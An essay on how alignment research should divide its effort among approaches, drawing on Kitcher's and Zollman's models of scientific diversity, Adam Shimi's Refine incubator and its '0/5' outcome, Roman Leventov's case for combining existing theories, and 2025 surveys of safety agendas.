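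Kitcher gave each method a function relating the number of people working on it to its chance of success. In an invented example of the same kind, ten researchers can work on method A, which succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) when n people use it, or on method B, which succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). One person on A has a 0.30 chance, two have 0.45, and the chance stays below 0.60 however many people join. If all ten work on A, moving four of them to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 0.01. Whether they help there depends on how the successes of the two methods are related.

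| How the successes are related | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B never both succeed | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| A and B succeed independently | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B succeeds only where A does | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the six people on A fail with probability 0.41, and the four on B succeed in about 28% of those failures, which raises the total chance of success to 0.71. If B succeeds only where A does, the field gains nothing by moving four people to it. Variety therefore helps only when the methods fail in different circumstances. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can succeed, which is the case most favourable to splitting. He did this to simplify the algebra and said that he could reach similar conclusions without it, but those conclusions would not hold if B succeeded only where A does.

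Splitting researchers between two methods can be a mistake even when the methods' failures differ. Suppose each extra researcher closes 5% of the remaining gap to a method's ceiling, instead of half. With all ten on A, the chance of success is now 0.24. Moving even one of them to B lowers that chance slightly, even if the two methods never both succeed, because each person on A still adds nearly as much as the one before.

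The same consideration determines how much one method's advantage matters. When each researcher closes half the remaining gap, and the methods never both succeed, moving one person to B is worthwhile unless A's ceiling is at least 512 times as high as B's. With the slower returns, that limit falls to about 1.6 times. Shimi's condition for operationalization pluralism doesn't depend on how far ahead the best option is, so it suits the first case much better than the second.

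Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people before they make much progress. The field should split if less than half the workforce is enough to achieve all that either method can, but everyone should work on the better method if it could make use of them all. Shimi left staffing out of his model, but in these examples the best strategy depends on the number of researchers, which matters for a field as small as alignment research was in 2022.

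Shimi had also set psychology aside, whereas Kitcher thought scientists' motives might solve part of the problem. Suppose scientists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, and some people leave for the weaker one. In the invented example, seven would settle on A and three on B. If the methods never both succeed, the community's chance of success is then 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.87. But if B needs a critical mass, nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group to B together.

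Real scientists do not know these probabilities. Kitcher defended them as an idealized version of ordinary judgments, such as the sense that too many people are using one method. Researchers can at least check whether two approaches depend on the same assumption. Two alignment proposals that assume future AI systems will resemble present neural networks may both fail if that assumption is wrong. Shimi's earlier advice to write down hidden assumptions may be more helpful here than his geometry.

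### How long should variety last?

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know a correct answer when they find one, researchers often have to judge a method from uncertain results, and a misleading result can persuade a whole field. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. Most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory decades later and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

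In 2010 Zollman published simulations of this kind of mistake. His simulated researchers choose between two methods that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. They start with random beliefs about these rates. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method they believe is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method.

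Groups in which everyone saw all the results did worse than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours. In a fully connected group, everyone could drop the better method at once after an unlucky run, and then nobody produced the results that would have corrected the mistake. In a ring, misleading results spread more slowly, and somebody usually kept using the better method.

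Zollman found that stubbornness could also preserve diversity. When researchers began with very strong beliefs, fully connected groups were more reliable than less connected ones. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough to protect a good method from early bad luck and then gives way to agreement. Shimi's four conditions cover when to have diversity, but he gave no rule for when to end it.

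*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated an earlier version of Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. Limited communication helped only when learning was especially difficult, that is, when there were few researchers, they collected little data in each round, and the methods were almost equally good. With ten researchers making 1,000 attempts each per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time and the other 50%. The advantage disappeared when the better method's success rate was 52.5%. In larger groups, the ring improved accuracy less and slowed learning more. When the methods differed by only 0.1 percentage points, fully connected groups of 100 chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and rings of 100 did so in every run, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on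 average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

These results weaken the case for keeping researchers apart, but not the case for temporary variety. Rosenstock and colleagues wrote that this "transient diversity" is needed in all the models they discussed. They preferred to get it by having some people keep investigating an unpromising theory, or by setting stricter standards of evidence, because neither method requires anyone to ignore good data.

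Later work has mostly kept the general idea and added conditions. Paul Smaldino and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many apparently different aids to teamwork all keep a group's approaches diverse for a time. Examples include sparse networks, reluctance to change one's behaviour and even errors in passing on information. Wu and O'Connor, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, warn that such mechanisms can also delay agreement on a theory that works. One option they find promising is for funding bodies to coordinate research topics.

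Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, also found that difficulty matters. He extended Weisberg's landscape simulations and found that a mixture of research styles helps only when the problem is hard enough. Currie, the philosopher from whom Shimi took the Maya burial, wrote *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch & Method Bias* (2019) with Avin. They studied what happens when a community prefers one kind of method whether or not it suits the situation. In their simulations, making the neglected method easier to use worked better than making the favoured one harder to use.

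Alignment research in 2022 looks like one of the difficult cases, with few researchers, little relevant data and no obvious winner among the approaches. But Zollman's researchers get direct evidence of how well a method works each time they try it, an advantage Shimi thought alignment researchers lacked. They can therefore correct a mistake about a method as long as somebody keeps using it. An alignment method could work on weak systems for years and still fail on much stronger ones, no matter how its users share their results. Zollman's researchers also have the better method available from the start, whereas Shimi would not have bet on any of the alignment proposals that existed.

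## What happened when Shimi tried to create new approaches, and what did others reply?

If none of the existing proposals was good enough, someone had to develop new ones. On 20 July 2022, a week before he published "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi announced a programme for this, called Refine, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*. He modelled it on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. It would pay a few people for three months to develop their own alignment ideas instead of joining an existing line of research.

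### Why new approaches were rare

Shimi blamed the shortage partly on mentoring. Almost every way into conceptual research went through established researchers, and newcomers who learn from a mentor also absorb the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is, which makes it hard for them to see the problem any other way. His main example was SERI MATS (now MATS), a training programme in which newcomers work on established researchers' agendas. He called this the "accelerated PhD" model.

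He also thought candidates were put off because they wrongly believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He answered that alignment had more breadth than depth, so knowing a few key ideas mattered more than reading everything, and that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy.

Those who started on their own anyway had trouble getting feedback. The Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers, and asking researchers directly doesn't help someone who doesn't know any. For example, a newcomer in America commented under the announcement that they had an idea about penalizing an AI for acquiring more computing power than it started with, but didn't know where to post it. Shimi suggested an organization that helps beginners and listed his doubts about solutions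 like the newcomer's.

The lack of feedback is hard to fix without making the mentoring problem worse, because the people best able to criticize a newcomer's idea hold the assumptions Shimi did not want newcomers to inherit. His solution was a mentor he called a generalist, who understands the alignment problem and can see the value and the faults of almost any approach, but has no agenda to recruit for. Shimi was Refine's only such mentor at the time.

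### Twelve weeks

Shimi selected applicants first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The programme ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London offices. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks to humanity's future, paid for it.

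The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers come to know things. They spent the other ten weeks repeating a cycle. A participant explored an idea, then discussed with Shimi its assumptions, where it failed and what was interesting about the failure. If they saw a way to improve the idea, the participant followed up the questions the discussion had raised; otherwise, the participant wrote it up and started on another.

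Shimi planned to evaluate participants at selection and again at the end of the programme, but not in between, because he thought constant judgement wears people down. For the final evaluation, five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) agreed to look at the work of at least some participants and say whether it excited them.

The design did not really free participants from a mentor's view of the problem. The reading list before the programme consisted of posts by five established researchers, and much of the two-week course was Shimi's own work, including productive mistakes and unbounded atomic optimization. His aim of steering people towards the hard part of the problem was sensible, but five people who learn alignment from the same person may end up with similar assumptions even if that person has no agenda.

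### None out of five

Shimi reported the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended. The programme had aimed to produce more people like Wentworth or Kosoy, each with a radically different research agenda. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, though not ones radically different from established approaches, and a third was still working out an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi wrote that by the original standard this was "0/5" and the pilot had failed, and he planned no second cohort.

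He was happy with much of the rest. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told him the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. In a footnote, he added that some participants had worked in alignment before and that he had also received negative feedback. He gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are usually so critical. That is reasonable, but he did not publish the five evaluators' verdicts, so readers cannot weigh the praise against the criticism.

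Shimi thought he had not pushed hard enough towards the target at any stage:

- He had advertised on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which many alignment researchers already belonged to. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of ending up with, say, a linguist or a sociologist.
- An independent researcher has to want to start on conceptual alignment right away, put up with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the participants did well on most of these, but each needed to improve on at least one.
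- The programme had consisted mostly of feedback and of discussions of two of Shimi's own ideas, epistemological vigilance and unbounded atomic optimization. He now thought it should have begun with a tour of the state of the art, explicit exercises, and an effort to poke as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment.

The first explanation is the most convincing, because the programme could hardly find unusual ways of thinking among people who read the same websites. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with the July announcement. A tour of the state of the art covers much less than the full literature, but it still exposes newcomers early to the established views that Shimi had wanted to keep at a distance. He may have learned that people need to know the existing approaches quite well before they can depart from them.

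### What can five people show?

The lack of a radically new agenda from a cohort of five is weak evidence against the programme. If each participant independently had a one in five chance of producing one, the cohort would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That would be a very high success rate in a field where Shimi could name most of the people with such agendas in one sentence. Even with a 40% chance each, about 8% of cohorts would produce none. The result therefore counts against extraordinary success but is compatible with anything more modest, including a programme well worth repeating.

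Shimi also had nothing to compare the result with. When a reader asked whether MATS or similar programmes had published figures on how many conceptual researchers they produced, he knew of none. A better test would be to split similar applicants between generalist and specialist mentors, then have judges compare their work a few years later without knowing which kind of mentor each had. The survey can't replace this, because participants could only guess what they would have done without Refine.

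It was also odd for someone with Shimi's views to judge the agendas so early. He had argued that good ideas often look unpromising at first, and the July announcement included a long passage by the writer Nassim Taleb about people who work for years without visible results. In his defence, he was scoring how different the agendas were, not whether they would succeed, and difference is easier to judge early. But a participant's third agenda may be much stranger than the first. The later careers of the five participants would be better evidence than the November count, although a new agenda from someone already experienced in the field might have little to do with three months at Refine.

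### A different target

Shimi also changed his mind about the goal of creating new researchers and new directions. He now thought it avoided the hard question of what people need to do to solve alignment and left that question to the next generation. He could accept this for a problem with plenty of time, where early efforts to develop people have decades to produce results. Even with little time, he might have pursued the goal if he had no ideas of his own. But his team at Conjecture was working on the hard question, and he believed that nearly every other organizer he knew was better than he was at bringing people into the field.

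This argument is mostly about how one person should spend his time. Other people could still accept all of Shimi's reasons for wanting more approaches and run a better version of Refine. He seems to have thought that they were already doing so to some extent. He recalled in the comments that when he conceived the programme, most of the alternatives did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had nothing to join in person. By November he was praising MATS, whose organizers had taken some of his material on the history of science and were trying to give participants a view of the field beyond their own mentor's. The main gap he saw was that MATS probably would not bring in people from very different backgrounds. He thought that PIBBSS, a fellowship that had brought together a more varied group, might.

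In September, while Refine was still running, Shimi next proposed methodological therapy, a plan to help researchers notice their work habits. He intended to try it first on the Refine participants and on Conjecture's interpretability team, which studied the inner workings of AI models. He warned that replacing a habit without understanding its purpose could slow people down. In terms of his four levels, the therapy was a move towards individual pluralism.

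### Roman Leventov's objection

Readers seem to have left no comments under "Levels of Pluralism", and the discussion took place under other posts. One reader defended Kuhn in a comment on *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, which Shimi had written for one of Refine's blog post days. The reader placed alignment in Kuhn's early stage of competing schools. That does not settle whether a field at this stage should look for more schools or improve the ones it has.

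In the spring of 2023, Roman Leventov, a software engineer who wrote about alignment, published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. He asked the programme to teach far more philosophy of science, and cited Shimi approvingly on why alignment is hard to learn about. A director of MATS replied that its training already aimed at breadth, depth and originality, and included workshops on research strategy. Leventov answered that he was somewhat against maximizing originality in theories of alignment, and quoted Shimi's call for "far more" conceptual approaches as the view he rejected.

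He gave his reasons in *For alignment, we should simultaneously use multiple theories* (2023). He argued that human values are too complex for any one mathematical theory to capture, unless the theory is so detailed that it amounts to simulating a person. Every usable theory would therefore miss some of them. He thought the field should stop looking for a single theory that solves alignment and apply several to the same AI, as engineers add one safeguard after another. For example, one theory might capture 90% of the complexity of human values, a second might bring the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. He said that these percentages were fictitious and that nobody could compute them.

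On this view, another new theory adds little. Leventov wanted the field to concentrate on at most five to seven existing theories, chosen for their scientific soundness, their support from major laboratories or influential researchers, and how easily people could build them into software. In the thread with MATS, he said that three or four would cover almost everything and that it did not matter much which ones. Existing approaches also had momentum, so AI companies were more likely to use them.

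Leventov was pessimistic about outsiders with brilliant ideas. He thought leading companies would not adopt those ideas, partly for social reasons and partly because the companies planned to have AI systems do alignment research. One commenter found this ridiculous and said that companies would surely use a real solution if somebody handed them one. Leventov replied that he had meant only that the companies did not intend to solve alignment once and for all before building the AI that would help them with it. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that such an AI could do this research safely inside a laboratory under human supervision.

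The argument depends on his claim that the existing theories are very unlikely to share a blind spot. If they all missed the same thing, adding more of them would not help. His way of choosing theories makes a shared blind spot more likely, since influential researchers may have influenced one another. It is also unclear how much the missing 3% matters. In Shimi's view, a strong optimizer would exploit whatever a simplified model leaves out, so a small gap could be as dangerous as a large one.

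### The reply from MATS

The director only partly defended Shimi's position. He wrote that MATS did not endorse maximizing originality and that good research also needed wide knowledge and technical depth. But he disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, because he thought there was "some chance" that alignment would need radically new paradigms. The alternative he had in mind was to build a first, roughly aligned AI with existing methods. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones.

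The director worried about relying too much on theories that treat AI systems as similar to people. A system trained to predict text might think more like an "alien god" than a human, and he expected that giving it human values would be hard. If so, theories of human cognition could share the sort of blind spot that Leventov considered unlikely. The director also feared that aligned systems would perform worse than unaligned ones and lose out to them. He preferred to look for highly capable systems that would still accept correction.

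Leventov doubted that alignment makes an AI much less capable, that the idea of an AI open to correction is coherent, and that anyone can build a powerful AI that is provably controllable. He gave about a 10% chance that he was wrong and the worry about competition was justified. The director disagreed on all three points, though he called a provably robust design "vanishingly hard in practice". A 10% chance is a lot for someone arguing against new approaches. Even a one in ten chance that the existing theories are not enough would justify some spending on others when the possible loss is a catastrophe, unless the search is hopeless.

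### Which levels were they defending?

All three wanted variety, largely at the same levels. Leventov's theories make human values concrete in different ways, so he was defending operationalization pluralism, but his list of theories was short and nearly closed. He also wanted different companies to develop different theories and share them, so that each could use several on its own AI. One project that combines many theories looks like Shimi's individual pluralism, and it is closer to Drexler's picture of engineering than to a contest between rivals.

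Shimi wanted new approaches and operationalizations, and the director wanted to keep some room for them. They mainly disagreed about whether to look for new options or develop the old ones. That disagreement can arise at every level, but Shimi's scheme doesn't capture it. A field with six mature approaches would get the same description as a field with six rough ones.

Leventov was more pluralist than Shimi at the level of the problem, where Shimi trusted variety least. For work outside alignment as he narrowly defined it, such as detecting anomalies, protecting information and governing a world with advanced AI, Leventov thought almost as much originality as possible would be good. The director counted some of the same topics as useful parts of a broader alignment problem, which makes them look more like approaches to one problem than separate problems.

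### The field in 2025

The number of research agendas has grown since this exchange. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gathered about 800 links, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attributed the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search. They added sections on model specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave), training a model's character, and systems of several AIs.

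The *Shallow Review* website also sorts agendas by the problem they might help with, and this shows that the field had much more variety on some problems than on others. The site lists 24 agendas for specifying human values, but only 6 for building an AI that does not resist shutdown or modification.

Such counts also depend on how finely one divides the field. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, groups three quite different techniques under value learning: reinforcement learning from human feedback, inferring goals from behaviour, and training a model on written principles. A reader could count these as one approach or three. The author also expected the list to favour the areas they knew best.

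Neither list is a good guide to the ideas Shimi was hoping for. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admitted that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already be written up as a paper, so strange early ideas are the most likely to be missing. The *Shallow review* also contains mistakes. A member of one group commented that the titles of the group's three listed outputs seemed to have been invented by a language model, and that a listed critique of its work did not seem to exist.

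Shimi has since moved away from the question of how alignment research should divide its effort. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, he asks how methods work in general and why people keep failing at certain problems. His examples include cooking, two-dimensional animation and recognizing good gelato. The name of his newsletter, *For Methods*, alludes to Feyerabend's *Against Method*. Like Feyerabend, he dislikes the idea of one true scientific method, but he thinks the variety of methods has an underlying structure that people can learn.
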